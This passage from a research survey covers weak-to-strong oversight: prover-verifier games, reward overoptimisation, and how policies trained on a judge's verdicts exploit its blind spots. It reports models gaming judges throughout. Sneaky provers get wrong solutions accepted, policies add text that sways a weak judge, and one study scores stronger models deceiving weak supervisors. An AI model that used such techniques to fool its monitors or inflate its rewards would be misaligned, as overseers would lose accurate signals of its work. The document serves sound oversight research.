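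Higher scores after retraining don't show that the failures are gone. Suppose a monitor has ten blind spots, each covering a separate 0.2% of bad cases, and misses nothing else, so its miss rate is 2%. If a search finds eight of the blind spots and retraining removes them, the miss rate falls to 0.4%. But a stronger model that knows one of the remaining two can still get bad cases of that kind past the monitor nearly every time.

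A better test is to search again after retraining to see whether failures are harder to find. Liu and colleagues trained a new searcher on the improved Gemma3-4B and retrained the model a second time, but judged the result by benchmark scores. They mention that further rounds brought further gains in early experiments, so the later searches were apparently still finding something to fix.

### Prover-verifier games

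A prover-verifier game builds this cycle of searching and retraining into a checker's training. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) took the idea from the theory of computation. A more powerful, untrusted model (the prover) sends a message about a problem to a weak, trusted model (the verifier), which then decides on the answer.

In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the sign, and the verifier learned to look there. When there was no sign, the prover sent the coordinates of the patch that looked most like one, and the verifier rejected it. The verifier could use the prover's help without trusting the prover, because checking one location is much easier than searching the whole image.

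A good verifier has two properties:

- **Completeness:** when the right answer is yes, some prover can convince the verifier of it.
- **Soundness:** when the right answer is no, no prover can convince the verifier that it is yes.

A false acceptance is a failure of soundness, but a false alarm is a failure of completeness only if no better presentation of the same good work would have persuaded the verifier.

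The verifier has to commit to a way of checking before it sees the problem and before the prover chooses its argument. If the verifier could choose its method after seeing the problem, it could just adopt the rule "answer yes" or "answer no", whichever was right, and would never learn to check anything. If the prover had to commit first, its best strategy would be to send nothing informative, since the verifier would use any information to expose its false claims. Anil and colleagues proved that when the verifier commits first, the stable outcomes of the game are exactly those in which the verifier is complete and sound. In their experiments, verifiers trained only with cooperative provers were easy to deceive.

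### The game with language models

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI played the game with models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems. A single large model was instructed to play either a helpful prover, which tried to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, or a sneaky prover, which tried to get incorrect ones accepted. In the main experiment, the verifier was pretrained with a thousandth as much computation as the prover.

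In each round, the researchers first trained a new verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the starting model and from the provers of all earlier rounds. They then trained a new prover against that verifier. Only the mix of solutions used to train the verifier changed between rounds, while the number of solutions per problem stayed the same.

The prover's reward depended on V′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for solutions to the same problem. Any solution that scored no better than average earned −1. Above the average, the reward was V′ if the solution suited the prover's role (correct for the helpful prover, incorrect for the sneaky one) and −V′ if it did not. With V′ = 0.5, a correct solution earned the helpful prover 0.5 and the sneaky prover −0.5, and an incorrect one did the reverse. The researchers could compute these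 rewards because they knew the right answer to every problem.

Language models can't achieve perfect completeness and soundness, so Kirchner and colleagues looked for improvement over the rounds. The sneaky prover needed more and more training to find incorrect solutions that the verifier scored as highly as correct ones. To rule out a side effect of one model playing both roles, they also trained separate sneaky provers with three different rewards, and these generally took longer to fool later verifiers too. After the first round, none of the three kinds of prover fooled verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power within the 8,000 training steps allowed. Two of the three still fooled verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's computing power until the fifth round.

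Making the verifier larger did not always help, since one as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a model similar to itself. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable, perhaps because it was too weak to check the solutions. The researchers could not rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused both results.

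The game also affected how well people could check the solutions. Kirchner and colleagues collected almost 16,000 judgements from 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. When the prover was trained only to get right answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors became less accurate. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge over the rounds. By the end, people could check them about as well as the starting model's solutions, and more of the helpful prover's solutions were correct.

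In a pilot study with design flaws, the contractors got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as the errors in them became fewer and subtler. If the result holds, the training that makes a verifier more robust also produces a model that is better at misleading people.

### The cost in accuracy

Training the helpful prover to produce solutions that are easy to check made it less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that it solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for a prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. It matters for oversight because developers may be reluctant to give up that much performance for work that a monitor can check.

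Kim and Lee largely avoid this drawback by dividing the work between two models. They train a solver only to get right answers, then leave it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution in a form the verifier can check, without changing the final answer. A sneaky version of the translator argues for wrong answers and is given the right answer so that it can avoid it. The faithful version loses reward when it makes a wrong answer from the solver look convincing.

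They tested this with Llama 2 7B as solver and translator and Qwen2-1.5B as verifier.

| System | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so translation lost almost no accuracy. The comparison with the ordinary game is less reliable. Kim and Lee point out that their version of that game did not let the prover reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the game's low score.

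The sneaky translator needed more training to succeed in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier was improving. But Kim and Lee report only two rounds and did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check. A translated solution also doesn't show how the solver reached its answer. That is acceptable if the verifier only has to check whether the answer is right, but it would be a problem for a monitor that has to determine why an agent acted as it did.

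### Which adversaries is the verifier hardened against?

A verifier learns to reject the kinds of bad work that its training adversary produces. Kirchner and colleagues' definition of soundness reflects this, since it covers only provers from the same class of models as the helpful prover. A more capable prover might find mistakes that no earlier prover could have produced. Kirchner and colleagues also call their test attacks "far from complete".

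Later verifiers were also harder to mislead for sneaky provers with different rewards, so the protection extended somewhat beyond the exact training conditions. However, those provers came from the same family of models and worked on the same kind of problems. In another experiment, the prover had no assigned role and trained only to raise the verifier's score, as in reward hacking of a fixed judge. The researchers again retrained the verifier each round on the resulting solutions. These verifiers became more robust to provers trained with the same reward, but only sometimes to sneaky provers trained with the other rewards.

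Training against an adversary can also teach the verifier to recognise which prover wrote a solution instead of judging whether it is correct. This shortcut works in training because most of the helpful prover's solutions are correct and most of the sneaky prover's are not, but it gives little protection against an adversary that writes differently. By the end of the first round, a very small classifier could tell the two provers apart almost perfectly, with an AUROC close to 1. In the last round it did no better than chance, so the verifier could no longer rely on style. With a different reward, the two provers kept distinct styles throughout, and the sneaky prover did not consistently take longer to succeed in later rounds.

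Every round of retraining also needs correct labels for the adversary's latest work. For grade-school mathematics, a program can supply them by comparing each final answer with the known one. But people use weak-to-strong oversight largely for work that they cannot easily check, so a successful deception could be labeled "correct" in the next round's training data.

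## What happens when a model is trained on a judge's verdicts?

Without correct labels, developers can't retrain a judge on its mistakes, so they may have to leave it unchanged and use its verdicts to reward a policy. The policy then moves towards outputs the judge accepts, including those it accepts by mistake.

### How training finds a blind spot by accident

Suppose that 20% of a policy's answers are right, 10% are wrong but fall in the judge's blind spot, and 70% are wrong in ways the judge recognises. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers, all of the answers in its blind spot and none of the rest. In a simple model of training, each round multiplies each kind of answer's share by 2^r, where r is the rate at which the judge accepts that kind, and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

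| Rounds of training | Right | Wrong, in the blind spot | Wrong, recognised by the judge | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 70% | 28% |
| 6 | 54% | 41% | 5% | 90% |
| 20 | 33% | 67% | 0% | 97% |
| 40 | 11% | 89% | 0% | 99% |

Training helps at first because it removes the mistakes that the judge recognises. Once those are gone, the judge accepts 100% of the remaining wrong answers but only 90% of the right ones, so the wrong answers slowly replace the right ones. The judge's pass rate rises the whole time, so a developer who looked only at that would think the model was steadily improving.

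This can happen even if the policy is no more capable than the judge. If the judge had accepted every right answer, accuracy would have levelled off at 67% instead of falling. When the policy can't solve a question at all, it produces no right answers to reward, so training favours the accepted wrong ones from the start.

### Reward overoptimisation

Researchers call this effect reward overoptimisation. A policy's score keeps rising while its true quality stops improving or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using reward models, which are judges that learn to score answers from people's comparisons of two answers. Because collecting enough human comparisons would have been expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They treated its scores as the truth, used them to label pairs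 of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels.

They optimised against the small reward models in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks its favourite. With both methods, the true score first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's answers have moved from where they started. The true score, counted from zero at the start, then follows

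best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly it wears off. With best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held up to n = 60,000.

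Random errors in the reward model would not normally cause such a fall. Suppose its score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Each extra point of the reward model's score then corresponds to half a point of true quality on average, so true quality rises more slowly than the score but does not fall. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mostly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, for which features such as length no longer indicate quality.

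Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimizing against them hurt the true score less. The size of the policy made little difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance, with about the same gap between apparent and true scores. This is mildly reassuring about strong policies with weak judges, though the comparison covers only two policy sizes. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and that the formulas may not hold for models that can.

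More training data for the judge also helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the true gain that grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons the judge learned from and K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation can't raise the limit and may do harm. In their experiments, the best true score achieved with a small reward model closely followed √(log M) as M grew from 600 to 300,000. If the gain were simply proportional to √(log M), 500 times as much data would raise it by only about 40%. They tested this by selecting and reweighting existing answers rather than by training a policy.

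Reward overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences as a stand-in for the true score.

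### A pass rate of 94% and an accuracy of 20%

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used DPO to train language models on their own verdicts. The main experiment used Qwen3-4B and grade-school math problems from the GSM8K dataset. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and scored each answer without seeing the correct answer. It then trained on pairs of its answers, each with one it had accepted and one it had rejected.

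Zhou compared the final answers with the correct ones using an exact-match check that played no part in training. On 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. These figures are averages over three training runs with similar results. In a longer version with five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy remained flat.

Accuracy was so low because Zhou had the policy answer in a fixed format with its reasoning mode switched off. The same model could solve about 93% of these problems when it worked them out itself as a judge. Zhou suppressed the reasoning to study a policy that makes many mistakes without changing the task, so the low accuracy does not show how Qwen3-4B normally performs on school mathematics.

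### Where the gap comes from

Let a be the policy's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge passes a × (1 − m) right answers and (1 − a) × f wrong ones, so

pass rate = a × (1 − m) + (1 − a) × f

Subtracting a gives the difference between the pass rate and the accuracy:

gap = (1 − a) × f − a × m

Before training, the judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of right ones. The formula gives

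0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507

which is the difference between 71.6% and 20.9%. After training, the judge accepted 90.6% of wrong answers and rejected 3.5% of right ones, which gives

0.798 × 0.906 − 0.202 × 0.035 = 0.716

The reported gap is slightly larger (0.735) because it is averaged over three runs, while these two error rates come from the run with the mildest effect. To match the average, the judge would have to accept about 93% of wrong answers.

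For every 1,000 questions, the figures from the mildest run work out as follows.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 201 | 195 |
| Right answers rejected | 8 | 7 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 515 | 723 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 276 | 75 |

More than two thirds of the final gap existed before training, because the judge was already bad at spotting wrong answers. Training removed most of the wrong answers that the judge could recognise, reducing their number from 276 to 75, while the total number of wrong answers hardly changed.

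The gap can't exceed 1 − a because f can't exceed 1, so a policy that is usually right leaves little room for a gap. When Zhou let the policy reason, its accuracy started at 83.6% and the gap after training was only 0.086. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions, accuracy started at 89.3% and the gap was −0.041, which means the judge rejected more right answers than it accepted wrong ones.

But a judge can be unreliable even when the gap is small. In the run with reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of wrong answers after training, and the gap stayed small because there were few wrong answers to accept. For a monitor meant to stop rare but serious failures, the share of bad cases it passes is more informative than the gap. A strong model may also have low accuracy on the hardest tasks, which are often the ones people most need help checking.

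### Is the judge's reward to blame?

Zhou repeated the training with the same data and algorithm but rewarded correct answers. Accuracy rose by 3 percentage points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy changed by less than one point. With the judge's reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points in this comparison and accuracy stayed flat, so the judge's reward seems to have caused the inflated pass rate. But the policy learned very little in this short training even with perfect rewards, so the flat accuracy is weaker evidence against the judge than it first appears.

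The effect occurs in more than one model, but not in every run. When Zhou used Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, with no real change in accuracy, and did not rise in the other two. Whether a policy ends up in a blind spot may depend partly on which answers it happens to sample early in training.

Selecting the answers a judge prefers can produce the same effect without any training. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and then judge them. For a program picked at random, the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate was 0.20. For the program the judge preferred out of 16, the gap was 0.588, though the share of programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. The model's reasoning mode was on this time, so the problem isn't limited to policies with suppressed reasoning.

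In the self-play experiments, the model that wrote the answers also judged them. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used separate judges that did not change during training. Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, to write out solutions to GSM8K problems, using reinforcement learning from the judges' verdicts in 12 combinations of policy and judge.

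The judges' pass rate on test questions rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the smaller policy's pass rate rose from 57% to 91% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With the worst judge, its pass rate reached 100% and its accuracy fell to 2%.

Wang also ran a control that rewarded correct answers. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges' rewards had probably limited its improvement. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so the judges' rewards may not have caused its lack of progress. But its accuracy was still 32% at the end of the control, so the judges' rewards probably caused the falls to 25% and 2%.

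Accuracy during training can hide the problem. In one combination, the accuracy of randomly sampled answers rose by 23 points. When the policy always chose the most likely next word, accuracy rose by only 3.5 points, well within the margin of error. The policy had mostly become more consistent in giving answers it already favoured.

### When the policy is stronger than the judge

Nearly all of Wang's judges were at least as large as the policies. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied a policy that became stronger than its judge. As the baseline for their study of debate, they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge solved about 67% of the test problems itself. The policy started slightly below that level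 and soon passed it.

The weak judge voted eight times on each of the stronger policy's solutions, and the reward was the share of votes in favour. Much as in the simple model above, the policy's accuracy rose at first, reaching 72.6%, and then fell. Its reward kept rising, so a developer without correct answers would not know when to stop training. A policy trained on correct answers reached 77.3%.

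The judge's verdicts also became less closely related to the truth, although the judge itself never changed. Its written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The policy had begun to add text that influenced the judge without helping to solve the problem. This kind of text appeared in about 90% of answers when training was 30% complete, and in almost all by 60%. The wrong answers that Zhou and Wang describe were mostly fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes, so training on a judge's verdicts can lead to both plausible errors and open manipulation.

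Tasks without a single right answer show a similar pattern. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), every policy trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge eventually scored very high with that judge. A much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, gave very low scores to the policies whose judges did not reason before giving a verdict. For policies trained with reasoning judges, the larger model's scores peaked higher and then fell less.

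### Do other judges accept the same wrong answers?

If self-play training had taught Qwen3-4B to exploit one judge's quirks, a different judge would catch the resulting mistakes. Zhou tested this by having four other models judge Qwen3-4B's answers from before and after the training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Right answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy's own judge) | 65.1% → 90.6% | 96.4% → 96.5% |
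| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% → 83.3% | 94.5% → 93.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 94.6% → 93.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 97.1% → 96.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 75.0% → 65.0% |

Every judge accepted more of the wrong answers after training, including a Qwen model 3.5 times as large as the policy. This also rules out Qwen3-4B merely having become a more lenient judge as it trained. On 255 questions, the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted the policy's wrong answer after training but had not all accepted its earlier answer. On 117 of these questions, none of the three had accepted the earlier answer.

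The carry-over varied between judges. The Llama judge's false acceptance rate rose by only 9 points, compared with 20 to 25 points for the two larger Qwen judges. The Gemma judge's rose by 15 points, but it had less room to rise. The Llama judge also accepted fewer right answers, so it was not much better than the others at telling right answers from wrong ones. Zhou reports that a panel of three judges still accepted most of the wrong answers, while a judge that had to commit to its own answer before judging rejected nearly all of them.

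Wang found less carry-over. A Llama judge with 3 billion parameters rescored wrong answers that had misled the Qwen judges during training. Wang measured the increase in the Llama judge's false acceptances as a share of the largest increase possible, so 0 means no increase from before training and 1 means that the judge accepts everything. The share was between 0.07 and 0.36 for answers that had misled the two larger Qwen judges. For answers that had misled the smallest, it was 0.05 with one policy and −0.18 with the other. So training against one judge can produce mistakes that mislead others, but the extent depends heavily on the judges.

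### Do a student's failures fall where its supervisor is ignorant?

Training could also produce failures that a weak supervisor cannot notice. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) looked for such failures in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, using a weak-to-strong experiment modelled on that of Burns and colleagues. The weak model learned from 4,000 correct examples to choose the less harmful of two replies, then labelled another 4,000 pairs to train the strong model.

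The researchers counted a case as known to a model if the model gave the right choice a probability of at least 75% after training on correct labels. This divides the test cases into four groups.

| | The weak model knows the case | The weak model doesn't know the case |
|---|---|---|
| **The strong model knows the case** | The supervisor could notice a failure | The strong model could have got it right, and the supervisor would probably miss a failure |
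| **The strong model doesn't know the case** | The supervisor could notice a failure | Neither model is a reliable guide |

They then added a second aim that conflicted with avoiding harm. In one version, the strong model earned an extra reward for preferring the harmful reply whenever it already leaned that way. In another, it also learned from 4,000 examples of which replies people found more helpful. The researchers collected the cases that the strong model got right without the second aim and wrong with it, and computed

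deception score = newly wrong cases that only the strong model knows / all newly wrong cases

When the models learned to score replies, the deception scores were about 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the weak supervisor was the smallest GPT-2 model. The scores rose as the strong model became more capable and fell as the weak model became more capable. The pattern was similar when the strong model learned only from the weak model's choices, without seeing its confidence in them. It also held in later tests with Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters.

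Part of this increase would occur even if failures were random, because a more capable student knows more cases that its supervisor doesn't. If those made up 30% of the relevant cases, random failures would produce a score of about 0.3. Yang and colleagues checked this with GPT-2-XL as the supervisor and found that the score grew faster than their share. They conclude that stronger models are probably more prone to deceiving weak ones.

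The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because the researchers built the conflicting aims into the training. In the first version, they directly rewarded the harmful choice, so it isn't surprising that the student made it more often. There is also a simpler explanation than deception for where the failures occurred. Where the weak model lacks knowledge, its labels are more often wrong or uncertain, so they train the student less strongly to choose the harmless reply. A competing reward would then have the most effect in those cases, even if the student had learned nothing about what the weak model knew.

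Yang and colleagues also compared students trained on weak labels with students trained on correct ones, without any second aim. Again, many of the extra failures were in cases that only the strong model knew, and their share grew with the capability gap. The researchers acknowledge that the students may just have learned the supervisor's wrong labels in those cases, and they ran each experiment only once. A monitor that lacks the same knowledge as the supervisor would probably miss these failures whether or not the student is deceiving anyone.

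## What decides which blind spot is found, and how fast?

A judge usually has several blind spots, and its overall accuracy poorly predicts whether a policy will exploit any of them. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained the same starting policies against two related judges, one a further-trained version of the other. The judges correctly classified 97.9% and 93.3% of a balanced set of answers. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one of three.

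### Exposure

A policy can learn to exploit a flaw only if it sometimes produces the kind of answer in question and the judge then accepts it. Lyu and colleagues multiply these two rates to get a flaw's exposure. For a training step with N answers,

exposure = N × (share of the policy's answers that show the pattern) × (share of those that the judge accepts)

Exposure is therefore the expected number of rewarded answers of that kind per step at the start of training. In their experiments, N was 256. Two of their runs used the same judge and show how the factors combine.

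| Run | Pattern | Produced by the policy | Accepted by the judge | Exposure | Exploited first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes |
| 1 | B | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| 2 | B | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes |
| 2 | C | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

In the first run, the judge accepted pattern B more readily than pattern A, but the policy produced A more than three times as often, so A earned more rewards and spread first. In the second run, the policy produced B more often than before, and B spread before pattern C, which was even more common but which the judge usually rejected. The judge was equally lenient towards B in both runs, so the difference came from the policy.

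### Thirty-six training runs

Lyu and colleagues worked with 14 known patterns of answers that contain no real mathematical work but that some judges still mark as correct, even though they have the right answer to compare with. Before training, they measured how often each of seven judges, with 0.5 to 35 billion parameters, accepted an example of each pattern.

On its own, the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced any of these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the training examples. The researchers made three versions of the policy and rotated these shares, so each pattern had each share once. This kept how often the policy produced a pattern independent of how lenient the judges were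 toward it.

The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps each. Of these, 24 trained the three versions of the policy with each of four judges, on easy and on hard problems. Another nine tested three more judges on hard problems, and the last three used a policy without planted patterns. A pattern counted as exploited once accepted wrong answers of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points in two tests in a row.

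The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 runs, and in each of them the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was the judge's worst flaw in only 6 runs and the policy's most common pattern in only 2, and in 5 runs it was neither.

Over the 24 runs with the first four judges, exposure separated the exploited patterns from the rest with an AUROC of 0.974. The judge's acceptance rate alone reached 0.937, and the policy's production rate alone reached 0.847. Exposure's lead over the acceptance rate looks small partly because either score easily rules out the many patterns that the judges almost never accepted. Predicting which pattern a policy will exploit first is a harder test.

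The 12 runs are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they started from only three versions of the policy. The researchers therefore made six new versions and planted just two patterns in each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs for which exposure and one of the two separate rates predicted different first patterns, and recorded their predictions before training. Exposure correctly predicted the first pattern found in all six runs, including the two in the table.

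In four other runs, a rule rejected one pattern outright, as a developer's patch might. Exposure predicted the first exploited pattern in three of these runs, while the judge's acceptance rate predicted it in none. In two of the runs, the researchers blocked the judge's worst flaw, which didn't change which pattern the policy exploited first. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had previously exploited first, and the policy found another with a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

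### How soon, and what comes next

Exposure also gave a rough idea of timing. Lyu and colleagues' fitted curve is approximately

step at which exploitation begins = 281 / exposure^1.03

so doubling the exposure roughly halves the wait. For pattern A in the first run, the curve gives step 82, and exploitation began at step 60. The prediction was loose, with a 90% range from step 44 to step 153, and all six two-pattern runs were faster than their central estimates. In the main runs, a pattern had usually earned a few hundred rewards before it spread.

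All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, even patterns with an exposure of up to 9.4 did not spread. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, may explain this, because it gives an accepted answer a larger advantage when the judge rejects most of the answers in its group. Each accepted answer gets an advantage of about 1.6 if the judge accepts two out of eight, but only about 0.7 if it accepts five. The hard and easy problems also came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation. But training on hard problems is probably common, because developers have most to gain from problems that a model often fails.

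Exposure is a weaker predictor of what happens later in training. In three of the six two-pattern runs, the second pattern also spread and had replaced the first by the end. In every run with this kind of late exploitation, the judge accepted the second pattern more often than the first. Suppose nearly every answer in a group shows pattern A, which the judge accepts 61% of the time. An occasional answer with pattern B, which the judge accepts 90% of the time, usually scores above the group's average, so training favours B. This can happen only if the policy still produces B occasionally. In the first run in the table, the policy had stopped producing B, and A remained.

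In a long training run, a judge's worst flaw can matter even if a patient developer first sees the policy exploit a milder one.

### Flaws that nobody planted

The experiment depended on planted patterns, so it doesn't show whether exposure predicts anything when the flaws and the habits are both natural. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studies natural errors in a different kind of checker. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 programming tasks and rewarded programs that passed each task's original tests. Each task has only about three tests, and they accept some wrong programs.

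Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed a much larger set. The count reflects both factors of exposure, how often the model writes wrong programs and how often the original tests pass them. It predicted fairly well which tasks would reward wrong programs during training (rank correlation 0.80). Results were similar for two other model families.

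However, the share of rewarded wrong programs did not grow over 400 training steps. On new tasks, the model finished only 0.2 percentage points behind a copy trained on the larger set of tests. Zhang concludes that training mostly selected mistakes the model already made and did not teach it new ones. The mistakes may not have spread because each wrong program fits only one task, while an empty answer that misleads a judge can work on almost any problem.

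*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checkers, gives a rule much like exposure for arithmetic tasks with planted flaws. The loss of accuracy tracked how often the policy initially produced the exploitable feature, multiplied by the advantage that the feature earned. The initial share of accepted answers that are wrong also matters. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), accuracy fell from the outset when that share was half, but when it was only a tenth, accuracy kept rising for as long as the researchers recorded it.

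Training can also make a judge's flaw easier to find if the feature it wrongly rewards tends to appear in good answers. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus to a judge's scores for one irrelevant feature at a time and trained Qwen3-4B on the resulting scores. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It started sooner when the feature had appeared more often in good answers than in bad ones early in training, presumably because training for quality made the feature more common. The researchers suspect that the features in the other two settings were too rare for the model to discover.

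How quickly the policy exploited a bonus after finding it seemed to depend on how easily it could produce the feature. When explicitly instructed, it produced three of the four features at least 95% of the time. It produced the fourth only 66% of the time, and that feature spread much more slowly. This comparison comes from a single run.

### Does the capability gap or the judge set the pace?

A stronger policy could change both factors of exposure, by producing different answers and by making mistakes that are harder to see. We might therefore expect exploitation to depend on how far the policy's ability exceeds the judge's (the gap account). On the judge account, exploitation depends on the judge's quality and not on the policy's ability. Both accounts predict exploitation of a weak judge, but if developers improve both models equally, the gap account predicts no change and the judge account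 predicts less exploitation.

To compare these accounts, Wang tested 12 combinations of policy and judge, crossing two policies with several judges so that some combinations had similar gaps but different judges. A study that pairs one policy with a series of judges can't make this comparison, because a better judge also changes the gap. In Wang's experiments, pass rates rose without much gain in accuracy.

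Wang measured a judge's quality by its AUROC on the policy's answers before training, and its lead over the policy by

lead = logit(judge's AUROC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The depth of exploitation was the rise in the judge's false acceptance rate by late in training, divided by the largest possible rise. For example, one judge accepted 26.5% of wrong answers at the start and 86% late in training, a depth of (0.86 − 0.265) / (1 − 0.265) = 0.81.

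Policies exploited better judges less deeply. The rank correlation between a judge's AUROC and the depth of exploitation was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation between the judge's lead and depth was only −0.30, and its interval included zero. Neither measure was clearly correlated with how soon exploitation began.

Wang had also chosen two pairs of combinations to compare directly. If the gap account were right, the judge with the larger lead in each pair should have held out at least as long as the other.

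| Pair | Policy | Judge | Judge's lead | Step at which depth reached 0.5 | Depth late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5B | Qwen 3B | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1.5B | Qwen 7B | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.5B | Qwen 3B | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

The opposite happened both times. The judge with the larger lead reached a depth of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner in the first pair and about 1.9 times sooner in the second. In both pairs, the judge that took longer to reach that depth was the better one by AUROC.

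Even so, 12 combinations can't distinguish between the two accounts. The formula for the lead subtracts the policy's accuracy, which takes only two values because there are two policies. Within each policy, ranking the judges by lead therefore gives the same order as ranking them by AUROC. Only comparisons between the two policies can distinguish the measures, and there are few of those. The correlations of −0.69 and −0.30 differ by 0.38 before rounding, but the interval for that difference runs from 0.00 to 0.95. The true uncertainty is larger because the combinations share policies and judges.

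The two accounts also overlap in principle, because a judge's measured quality depends partly on which policy's answers it is judging. Four of Wang's judges assessed both policies, and all four had a lower AUROC on the larger policy's answers. The weakest of the four fell from 0.740 to 0.677. The judge account therefore already includes some of the effect of a stronger policy.

The main limitation of Wang's results for weak-to-strong oversight is that nearly all the judges were at least as large as the policies. The one exception, Qwen3-0.6B, judged the 1.5B policy and was barely weaker than it, solving 58.5% of the test problems itself compared with the policy's 61%. The depth reached 0.98 with this judge, but it had also reached 0.97 with a judge the same size as the policy, which left almost no room for a larger effect. The results are therefore evidence about good and bad judges of weak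 policies, and hardly test a weak judge facing a strong policy.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) varied the policy's size more and kept the judge the same. They trained policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini checking each answer against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, they examined the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had just begun to mark as met. Early in training, three stronger models unanimously judged about 39% of these criteria unmet. This share rose by about 25 percentage points for all three policies.

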